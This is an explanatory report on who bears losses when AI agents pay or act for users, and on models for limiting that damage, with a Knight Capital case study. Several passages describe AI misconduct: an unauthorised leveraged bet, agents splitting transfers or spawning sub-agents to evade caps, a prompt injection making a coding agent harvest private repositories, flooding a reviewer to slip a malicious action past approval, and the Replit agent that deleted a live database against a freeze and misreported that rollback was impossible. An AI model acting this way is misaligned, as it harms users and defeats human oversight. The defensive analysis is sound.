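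### Can a user undo the delegate's own mistake?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers the purchase but does not change most payment rules. It expressly excludes transactions to the extent that UCC Articles 4 and 4A govern them. If a user cancelled a contract under UETA, the merchant would owe a refund, but the bank would have no duty to reverse the wire payment.

The Future of Privacy Forum quotes the Act's definition of an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The software need not be intelligent, and an AI delegate that shops unattended easily fits the definition. Section 14 allows such programs to form contracts that no person has reviewed, so users need to know whether the Act also lets them get out of a mistaken one.

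Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* allows an individual to avoid the effect of their own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly on learning of the error. Under the uniform text, they must also take reasonable steps to return what they received and must not have benefited from it. For example, a shopper who meets these conditions can cancel an order if they typed 100 instead of 1 and the shop's website took the order without a confirmation page.

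Section 10 has two competing readings when an assistant buys on a customer's behalf. Under one, the customer can reverse a mistaken purchase if the assistant provided no way to prevent or correct the mistake. Stanford Law School's commentary, which takes this view, gives the example of an assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The right to reverse the purchase would apply even if the provider's terms put all responsibility on the customer, because contracts cannot override the provision. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section in much the same way.

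The wording fits this broad reading badly. If the user asked for one mug and the assistant ordered 100, the user made no error. The assistant was also working for the user, so it is hard to call it the electronic agent "of another person". The argument is stronger if the user typed 100 by mistake and the assistant belongs to the company that offers it, because the user then made an error in dealing with someone else's software. But the shop would lose the sale, and it may never have seen the conversation or had a chance to correct the mistake.

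The *Maine Revised Statutes* use slightly different wording, referring to the electronic agent "of a person". A user who mistyped an instruction to their own delegate has a better case in Maine, because the user's delegate is also the agent of a person. But the section covers only errors made by the individual, so it would not apply if the delegate misread a correct instruction.

A user could also argue that if the delegate's click binds the user, the law should count its mistaken click as the user's mistake. The shop's automated checkout is certainly the electronic agent of another person. This is probably the best case for the broad reading, but it would rarely succeed against an ordinary online shop. Most shops display the basket before payment, so the delegate would have had an opportunity to correct the order and not used it.

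The narrow reading therefore seems more likely where the delegate itself made the mistake, but Stanford Law School's commentary describes the law here as largely untested. It also raises the question of whether, on the broad reading, any purchase by a delegate would be final before the user had a chance to review it, and how long that chance would have to last. Section 10 does not set a number of days for this review.

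A user who cannot rely on section 10 may still plead mistake under ordinary contract law. In another of the commentary's examples, an assistant books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The customer would have to show, among other things, that they did not bear the risk of the mistake, and that either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel in France might have had reason to know of the mistake if the booking included a note about a conference in Texas, but most bookings have no such note.

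The table lists the main deadlines and what they require.

| Rule | Clock | What starts it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCC 4-406, repeated forgeries | Reasonable time, up to 30 days; agreements often shorten it | Bank makes the statement available | Examine it and report, or generally bear later forgeries by the same person |
| UCC 4-406, final limit | One year; agreements may shorten it | Bank makes the statement available | Report the forgery or alteration, or lose the claim |
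| UCC 4A-204, unauthorised wires | Reasonable time, up to 90 days | Customer receives the bank's notification | Report the order, or lose interest on the refund |
| UCC 4A-205, erroneous wires | Reasonable time, up to 90 days | Customer receives the bank's notification | Find and report the error, or pay the bank's resulting loss |
| UCC 4A-505, final limit for wires | One year | Customer receives notification identifying the order | Object, or lose the refund |
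| Regulation E, lost or stolen card | Two business days | Consumer learns of the loss or theft | Tell the bank, or face a cap of $500 instead of $50 |
| Regulation E, statement | 60 days | Bank sends the statement | Report the transfer, or face uncapped liability for later ones |
| Card chargeback | Up to about 120 days, sometimes longer | Varies with the network and type of dispute | Dispute the charge with the card issuer on a recognised ground |
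| UETA section 10 | Promptly | Individual learns of the error | Notify the other party, return what was received and take no benefit from it |

### Days to object, seconds to settle

Consumers normally have months to spot a strange payment. At one payment a minute, an AI agent would make 43,200 payments in a 30-day statement period and another 86,400 before the 60-day reporting period ended. The statement would be far too long for most people to read. Regulation E extends its time limits for extenuating circumstances, but the examples Benton mentions, hospitalisation and extended travel, are not much like having too many lines to check.

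Instant payments shorten the time for stopping a transfer without changing the deadlines for disputing it. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. To prepare for it, the Federal Reserve (2022) amended Regulation J, the rule for its own payment services. Under Article 4A, a transfer is complete once the recipient's bank accepts the order. A consumer's FedNow payment can also fall under Regulation E, which prevails if the two sets of rules conflict, according to official commentary reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

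If a thief sends a consumer's money through FedNow, the recipient may have final payment within seconds, while the consumer still has weeks to claim a refund from the bank. The bank owes that refund even if it cannot get the money back. A user whose AI agent made the payment usually has no such right, because the payment counts as authorised. That user can stop the payment only before the recipient's bank accepts the order, which on FedNow happens too quickly for a person to act.

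Stablecoins may also remove the bank from a payment. Regulation E places its duties on a financial institution that holds the consumer's account or issues the means of access to it, so a user who keeps stablecoins in a wallet that only the user and the delegate control has no such institution to notify. The right to cancel a purchase under section 10 would also be of little use to delegates that buy data from one another, because a buyer cannot give up the benefit of data it has already used.

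### Who should pay

The 2026 dispute over liability is partly about whether these rules are good enough. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent instead makes an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses the money. Researchers whose work he covers argue that nobody currently has to repay the user.

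The existing text largely favours banks, and Wells Fargo took the same position in its November notice to customers. Goodwin considers the allocation of losses between users and banks largely settled, and adds that banks can further reduce their exposure by restricting the use of their cards and credentials with AI agents. Industry representatives have been less confident. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, urged Congress and regulators to consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make. In the same exchange with Representative Bill Foster, published by the institute as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), she asked "who is a consumer in that situation". Banks also have to decide in practice whether to trust an AI agent that logs in to move money, according to American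 Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

Regulators could still shift more of the loss to banks. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, raised the problem of who is responsible for agents' transactions in a June speech. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's account of the speech, *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, warns that gaps in the chargeback and liability rules could expose banks to large-scale demands for redress. The department has not proposed a rule, but the firm expects it to hold the regulated company behind a product responsible, because it can supervise card issuers and lenders but not merchants.

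Merchants worry less about theft than about customers who regret what their agents bought. Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026), in a talk for the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body for online sellers and payment firms, said the real challenge was legitimate mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a failure of delivery when they just dislike a purchase. The merchant then usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block agents if they cannot prove that customers authorised the payments. Shopify's new evidence for merchants is meant to help them prove this, and would make chargebacks harder for users to win.

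Consumer advocates, banks and policymakers attended a 2025 symposium on payments by AI agents held by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The resulting white paper from Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies gaps in law and regulation. At the November banking conference covered by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney went further, arguing that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

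The attorney's proposal has a practical advantage because the provider holds the user's instruction and controls whether the software asks before it pays. Users may already have a legal route to the same result. A program cannot be a legal agent, but Stanford Law School's commentary suggests that the company operating it might be one, and would then have a duty to act in the customer's interests. Providers can add disclaimers, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on users. Making providers pay would also have a drawback. Goodwin points out that asking users to approve the terms of every purchase reduces risk but makes the product less attractive.

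Providers would also need to know when an agent had exceeded its instructions, which the records may not show. In May, Digital Transactions (2026) reported that the U.S. Payments Forum, which includes banks, card networks and merchants, still considered responsibility for failed agent transactions unsettled. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority. But Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the retailer and the payment service. In the shirt dispute, all three companies could produce accurate records and still disagree about whether the user had authorised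 the purchase.

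## Models of how much damage is done before someone notices

Liability rules decide who pays for a delegate's mistakes, but the size of the bill depends largely on how long the mistakes go on. The simplest model of a principal's exposure multiplies three quantities:

exposure = wrong acts per hour × value of each act × hours until the principal notices and stops the agent

Suppose a purchasing clerk misreads a catalogue and places 20 wrong orders of $40 each per eight-hour day. If a manager catches the mistake after six working hours, the clerk has placed 15 wrong orders worth $600. An AI delegate that makes the same mistake 30 times a minute would place 10,800 wrong orders, worth $432,000, in the same six hours. The price per order and the time to detection are the same, but the delegate orders 720 times as fast. To limit the loss to $600, the manager would have to stop it within 30 seconds.

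The rate of wrong acts is the rate of all acts multiplied by the share that are wrong. A delegate that places 300 orders a minute and gets a tenth of them wrong loses money as fast as one that places 30 and gets them all wrong. But its mistakes are harder to find because they are mixed in with 270 good orders a minute.

The time to notice and stop also has several parts, because somebody has to spot the error, decide to act and make the stop take effect. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on withdrawing permissions from software agents, multiplies an agent's speed by its credential's lifetime to calculate how many acts the agent can perform before the credential expires. If the delegate's credential lasts an hour and nobody checks it again in that time, the delegate can place up to 1,800 more orders, worth $72,000, after the manager has decided to stop it. Revoking the credential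 early would help, but it does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026), so the manager would still have to ask the suppliers to cancel those.

### A check against human fraud

Records of employee fraud give a rough check on the formula. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $9,400 a month. The product is about $113,000, close to the actual median loss of $104,000. Losses also grew roughly in proportion to time. For frauds that lasted between seven months and four years, the median losses work out at about $7,000 to $14,000 a month.

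These were deliberate thefts, and the thieves tried to hide them in 89% of cases, so an honest mistake might be noticed much sooner. Still, at $1,200 a minute, the delegate passes the typical fraudster's monthly total in eight minutes and the median loss in under an hour and a half.

Frauds detected through surveillance or monitoring had typically lasted six months, compared with 24 months for those that the police reported to the victim. A company that cut its detection time by the same factor of four would reduce the delegate's loss from $432,000 to $108,000, still 180 times the clerk's.

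### An uncertain time to notice

The example assumes, for convenience, that six hours pass before anyone notices, but a principal rarely knows this figure in advance. Suppose that nine times out of ten somebody notices a faulty delegate within ten minutes, but the tenth time it fails on a Friday evening and runs for 63 hours, until Monday morning. The average time to notice is about six and a half hours, close to the example's figure. But the usual loss is at most $12,000 and the weekend loss is more than $4.5 million, so planning around the average would not prepare a company for either.

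An automatic alarm can shorten the wait, but it will sometimes go off falsely. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as change-point detection, the statistical problem of finding when a stream of data starts to behave differently. The aim is to detect the change quickly while keeping false alarms to an acceptable level. If the delegate normally places up to 60 orders an hour, an alarm on the hundredth order in any hour would sound after three minutes and 20 seconds, when the delegate had committed $4,000. An alarm on the 65th would sound about a minute earlier but would also go off on unusually busy days, and a manager who has answered a dozen false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

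An alarm on volume would also miss a delegate that kept to its usual 60 orders an hour but sent them all to the wrong supplier. After six hours, that delegate would have committed $14,400.

### Capping the number of acts

A rate limit reduces exposure even if nobody notices anything. A common version is the token bucket, which holds at most b tokens. The system adds r tokens an hour, and each order uses one. A delegate with an empty bucket has to wait.

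Network engineers use the same device to control data traffic. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in the internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, set out the usual rule that a sender can transmit no more than b + rt in any period of length t, where b is the bucket's capacity and r is the rate at which it refills. Emory University explains that a sender transmits the most by starting with a full bucket, because it can then use all b tokens at once and each new token as it arrives.

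If the company gives the delegate a bucket of 10 tokens that refills at five an hour, the delegate can place 10 wrong orders in the first 20 seconds and then one every 12 minutes. It can place at most 10 + (5 × 6) = 40 orders in six hours, worth $1,600, and at most 325 over the 63-hour weekend, worth $13,000. The limit does not depend on how fast the delegate could work, and a long delay in noticing costs much less.

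The limit applies to good orders as well as bad ones, so the company cannot set it below the number of orders it needs. If it needs 300 orders a day, the refill rate has to be at least 12.5 orders an hour, and six hours of mistakes could then cost $3,400. A company that bought the delegate to place thousands of orders an hour would have to set the limit so high that it prevented very little damage.

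A token bucket also doesn't limit the value of an order. A delegate that orders 50 items instead of one still uses a single token. If each of the 40 orders came to $2,000 instead of $40, the loss would be $80,000, so the company needs a cap on value as well.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* proposes a stricter limit, a credential that works for a fixed number of operations and then has to be renewed. A credential good for 20 orders would allow at most 20 wrong ones, or $800, however long the delegate took to place them. In the paper's 120 experimental runs, no agent exceeded its limit. But the limit applies to each credential, so a delegate with five of them could place 100 orders.

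Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, apply the token bucket to permissions instead of acts. An agent uses up tokens for every minute it holds extra authority, such as access to a private folder, and loses that authority when its tokens run out. As with the number of orders, the extra authority it can hold over a period is limited to the starting balance plus the refill, plus anything a person adds. Revocation takes time to spread, so the agent may exceed the limit by whatever it holds during that delay. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa warn that the limit applies to exposure and not to harm, because a leak of private data can happen in seconds. They would ban such acts or require approval for each one.

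### Holds and the time to review

A hold gives the principal time to cancel orders without slowing the delegate. If the manager notices the fault after T hours and each order waits H hours before it goes to the supplier, only the orders from the first T − H hours have gone through. With a four-hour hold, the manager who notices after six hours can cancel the last four hours of orders and loses $144,000 instead of $432,000. A seven-hour hold prevents the whole loss. No hold prevents any loss if the last order goes to the supplier before anyone notices the fault.

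This calculation assumes that the manager can cancel all the waiting orders together. That is reasonable if every order is wrong for the same reason, but some faults affect only certain orders and leave no obvious pattern. Somebody then has to read the orders one at a time. At two minutes each, 10,800 orders take 360 hours. One person working an eight-hour shift during a 24-hour hold would review 240 of them.

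The principal also has to decide what happens to orders that nobody reviews in time. Under an ordinary hold, they go ahead. Besanson (2026) argues that they should fail instead in *SARC*, a design for building legal requirements into AI agents. In its worked example, an AI agent's purchase order for €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a human decision, and the system refuses it if none arrives. Refusing by default would eliminate losses on unreviewed orders, but the company would also lose every good order its reviewers were too busy to approve.

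### Review as a queue

Orders that arrive faster than a reviewer can read them form a queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review large volumes of AI output, calculates the backlog at the start of the next period as the old backlog plus the review time that new arrivals need, minus the reviewers' capacity. The backlog cannot fall below zero.

The delegate creates 60 hours of reading every hour, and a single reviewer can do one. The backlog therefore grows by 59 hours every hour and reaches 354 hours after six hours. The company would need 60 people reading without a break to keep up.

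Review can fail well before the backlog starts to grow without limit. Besanson uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and review times vary. For one reviewer who averages two minutes per order, the model gives the following waits.

| Orders sent for review per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
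| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Besanson's test is whether the wait for review is shorter than the time in which somebody can still undo the act. If the supplier ships half an hour after an order, a reviewer who receives 29 orders an hour will read many of them too late, even if there is enough time in the hour to read them all. The model assumes that requests arrive independently. A faulty delegate sends them in bursts, so the real waits would probably be longer.

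The two minutes can also vary. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute that a reviewer spends on one AI draft delays everything behind it. Reviewers who take this into account check fewer drafts when the queue is long and more when errors would do more damage. That may be sensible for the workflow as a whole, but it reduces scrutiny of a delegate that suddenly produces many orders, which is when scrutiny is most needed.

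*Flow-by-Flow* proposes admitting to the queue only as much as the reviewers can handle and sending anything beyond a submitter's allowance through a more costly route. This guarantees that the reviewers' workload stays within their capacity, but a second queue forms if the costly route has too little capacity. Reid and colleagues similarly propose slowing or pausing AI agents when the reviewers fall behind.

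Grouping requests saves more time than hiring reviewers. Parkinson and colleagues simulate an attack in which hidden text on a public web page tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code. The agent asks for access to one private repository after another until its budget cannot cover a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 repositories, during a task that should have needed none. An owner who saw 22 separate requests might approve several before noticing anything odd. The simulation is only an illustration and had no human participants.

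In the ordering example, the company could group each 20 minutes of orders into a batch of 600. If the reviewer spends 10 minutes on each batch, the 18 batches from six hours of ordering take three hours, and one person can keep up. But that allows one second per order, so the reviewer is checking totals and suppliers, and would notice a wrong supplier on all 600 orders but easily miss a wrong part number on three of them.

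Random checks are another way to save time. Suppose the reviewer reads every hundredth order and recognises a wrong one half the time. Each wrong order has a one in 200 chance of being caught, so on average 200, worth $8,000, go through before the first catch. The delegate places another 60 while the reviewer reads, which brings the loss to about $10,400. A faster delegate reaches its 200th wrong order sooner, but the loss is nearly the same as long as the reviewer keeps up. Random checks limit the loss only if one catch leads the reviewer to the cause of the other wrong orders, because fixing one of several unrelated mistakes doesn't stop the rest.

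### When more review makes things worse

All of these calculations treat a tired reviewer as equal to a fresh one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a software guard gives each action by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews passes a set capacity. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, it reaches 20% at the 65th review.

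Turan applied the model to 125 actions, such as deploying code or deleting files, most of them deliberately hard to judge. If the guard sends few actions to the reviewer, it lets dangerous ones through by itself, but if it sends all of them, the reviewer becomes too tired to catch later dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions for review worked best, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when all were sent. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when all were sent.

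This result follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, as the paper acknowledges. A reviewer who never tired would do best by reviewing everything, and one who took breaks might recover, which the model does not allow. Turan did not observe real reviewers, so the model cannot show where the peak lies for them. Finding it would require experiments that measure people's detection rates. The model does support a weaker conclusion, that each unnecessary request for approval can use up attention needed later for a dangerous one.

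An attacker could exploit this. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones sent to a guard, backed by a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The paper also measured how far reviewers agree about which actions are risky. The three reviewers were all a language model that Turan had told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa on the 125 actions was 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The statistic is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the answer depends a lot on a reviewer's attitude to risk. People might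 agree more or less than these three did.

Reviewer fatigue matters much more when a delegate gets one order in a thousand wrong than when it gets every order wrong. Even a reviewer who catches one mistake in five would probably catch one within the first few orders if every order were wrong, but that reviewer would miss four out of five of the rare mistakes.

### Four payments and one correction

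Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, study a loss that doesn't depend on the agent's speed or on how long people take to notice. In their example, a finance agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves an original and an alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one payment may switch to its alternative. The business later decides to switch the payment of 12. But an attacker has taken control of the agent, and the payments fall due before the settlement service that carries them out can check which plan the business chose.

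The payer could try to enforce the rule by capping the total sent to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12, or the business could not switch its largest payment. The attacker then sends the 12 to its old recipient, which is now wrong, and sends all three payments of 4 to their alternatives. These total 12, which is within the cap, so all 24 units go to the wrong people.

A cap on the number of switches works better. If only one payment may go to an alternative, the attacker can still send the payment of 12 to its old recipient but can redirect only one of the payments of 4, so 16 units go to the wrong recipients. No rule could do better without more information. The payer approved a plan that switches one payment of 4 and leaves the other three payments unchanged, so a service that has no record of which plan is current must accept it.

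The loss falls to zero if the service can verify the current plan before every payment's deadline, for example from a fresh signed statement by the payer. If only some payments can wait for that check, the worst loss with one permitted switch is the sum of the two largest payments that cannot wait. In the example, if the payment of 12 can wait and the three payments of 4 cannot, the attacker can misdirect at most 8 units. If only one payment of 4 cannot wait, the worst loss is 4 units.

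Counting switches is often only slightly better than capping their total value. Zheng and colleagues found that counting cut the worst-case loss by 16 to 17% in batches of 16 to 64 simulated bank payments, with switches allowed on a quarter of them. On another set of test payments, with the original payment sequences intact and one switch allowed, counting cut the loss by only 2.7%. The two methods lead to the same worst-case loss if all the payments are equal or if the payer allows switches on half of them or more. A company could also set the same count limit by hand. Verification helps much more because it can remove the loss altogether.

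Delays between a correction and its enforcement happen in ordinary payments. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which paid $544 twice because somebody cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. The university never recovered the money.

### Errors that arrive together

Limits on each agent keep the total loss low only if the agents rarely go wrong at the same time. Suppose the company runs 20 agents, each with the token bucket described above and a 1% chance each day of a fault that costs $1,600. If the faults are independent, three or more agents fail together on about one day in a thousand, so the company will seldom lose more than $3,200 in a day. If the agents are copies that share the fault, all 20 fail together on one day in a hundred, and the company loses $32,000. The average daily loss is $320 in both cases.

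Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a more realistic version with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate up to $250,000 in unrecoverable losses per trading day. A warning of rising prices then prompted all the agents to buy at once. Every order passed the checks on the individual agent, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

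A circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit worked well only if it received loss data immediately, in which case losses ended 3% above the limit. If the data arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the buying rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Mohammadi's alternative is a shared budget, from which the system deducts the estimated unrecoverable part of each order before the agent can place it. This kept every run within the limit when the estimates were right. But when the same event that set off the buying also cut the share of money the company could recover from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. The budget also let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and some of those it blocked might have been good purchases.

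To test whether agents act together, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. These were test environments, but the result gives good reason to doubt that copies of one agent will make independent mistakes.

### Limits that an agent can get round

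Every bound above also assumes that the agent cannot change the limit or avoid it. Parkinson and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption, because a limit on the credentials one system issues doesn't cover a password left inside a tool or a token kept by another server. They make an agent share its budget with any sub-agents it creates, since it could otherwise get a new allowance by creating one. Zheng and colleagues add that renewing a credential must not reset the count of payments already made under it.

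An agent can also split a large act into small ones. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual caps, and the whole sum went through. With a shared budget, only $459,000 went through, because the budget tracked the total value transferred instead of the number of transfers. In the company's case, if the delegate can open a second account with its own token bucket, the limit rises from 40 wrong orders in six hours to 80.

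## Accident reports: Knight Capital and AI agents

In the simplest model of exposure, the loss grows with the time before the principal stops the agent. Accident reports make it possible to split that time into noticing a problem, finding its cause, and stopping it. The most thoroughly documented case is Knight Capital's stock-trading failure in 2012, years before today's AI agents, in which ordinary software repeated one mistake millions of times.

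### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, much of it for retail brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, gave the fullest account of Knight's accident on 1 August 2012 in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

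Knight used an automated router, SMARS, which took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. In late July the firm was adding code to the router so its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

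Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, it would keep sending orders after filling the customer's order, but this did no harm as long as nothing switched Power Peg on.

Starting on 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, and one of them missed a server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server.

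Over the next 45 minutes or so, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. Knight put the loss at $440 million in a statement the next day (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*) and had raised the figure to $461.1 million by October (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

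### Noticing, diagnosing and stopping

Knight could first have noticed the problem at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. The router was already processing some orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of employees about the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since a notice that an old function is disabled does not seem urgent. An employee who had understood one of the emails could have fixed the eighth server before it made any unwanted trades.

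Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order.

Diagnosis took much longer. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the 212 orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router.

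The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, which began to multiply their orders too.

Knight could have stopped the trading without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for responding to such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, triggered when losses passed a limit. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2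 million in less than a second.

If Knight lost money at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have cut the loss to about $51 million. The true saving is uncertain because much of the loss came from Knight's own effect on prices. Popper explains that the firm's buying pushed up many stocks, and that it appears to have lost money when it had to sell them back at lower prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

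Much of the loss was therefore due to speed. The SEC said that fast automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The average loss was only about $115 a trade. A person making one such trade every ten seconds would have lost about $31,000 in 45 minutes, and probably less, because 270 trades would hardly have moved prices.

Speed also removed the people who used to catch such errors. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that until about ten years earlier, staff took most orders by telephone and passed them on by hand, and at each step someone who knew the market could spot a likely error. The letter names several controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a cap on orders per period, a limit on the firm's position and a "kill switch", all of which can work before anyone understands the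 fault.

### Why most of the trades stood

Exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, but they had narrowed this power after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Under rules that the SEC (2010) approved, if an event affected 20 or more stocks, exchanges could cancel only trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price. The rules' exception for system failures covered the exchange's own systems, not those of a firm trading there. Exchanges also generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting an error.

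*Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* (Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak) reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, including Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Most of Knight's trades were probably too close to the normal price to qualify for cancellation, since the SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

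Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have reduced the number of mistaken trades it had to buy back, and the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he respected the decision but thought "by any definition this was an error". At a conference in September, he objected to putting a firm at risk over a big mistake by "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

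Nobody seriously disputed that the trades were a mistake, but other firms had relied on them. Some commenters on the 2010 rules had warned that if an exchange cancels one of two offsetting trades, the trader is left exposed on the other. Agency law limits a principal's power to back out of a deal for a similar reason. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the rules had given the market certainty about which trades exchanges could cancel, according to *SEC* (2012), a summary by the law firm CMS.

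Knight survived by selling a large part of itself to a group of investors for about $1.50 a share. The SEC (2013) later announced that the firm would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from a user's descriptions. He told the agent to make no more changes to the code. When he returned, it had deleted the app's live database, according to a Fast Company report that *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

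The deletion may have taken only seconds. The evidence is a message from the agent quoted in Fortune (2025): "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The app was only nine days old, although the contact data may have taken longer to collect. A language model wrote the message when Lemkin questioned it, so it is much weaker evidence than a system log. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when a database query returned nothing, which many news stories repeated, is weak evidence for the same reason.

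Lemkin noticed the deletion when he came back to the project, so the delay depended on how long he had been away. By then the deletion was complete. When he asked the agent what had happened, it confirmed the deletion but wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy, would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

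Lemkin got the data back. Fortune and the software engineer Vanlightly credit him with the recovery, while Fast Company credits Replit. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration that used real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. He had spent roughly that long on the whole project, so the figure may overstate his loss.

Speed had little to do with this accident. An employee with the same access could have deleted the database just as quickly with a single command. The agent could do this because Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, and because the freeze was only an instruction in a chat, which the software did not enforce.

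Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that deleting the data was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began separating test and live databases automatically, which would have protected the live data however fast the agent worked. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a real freeze.

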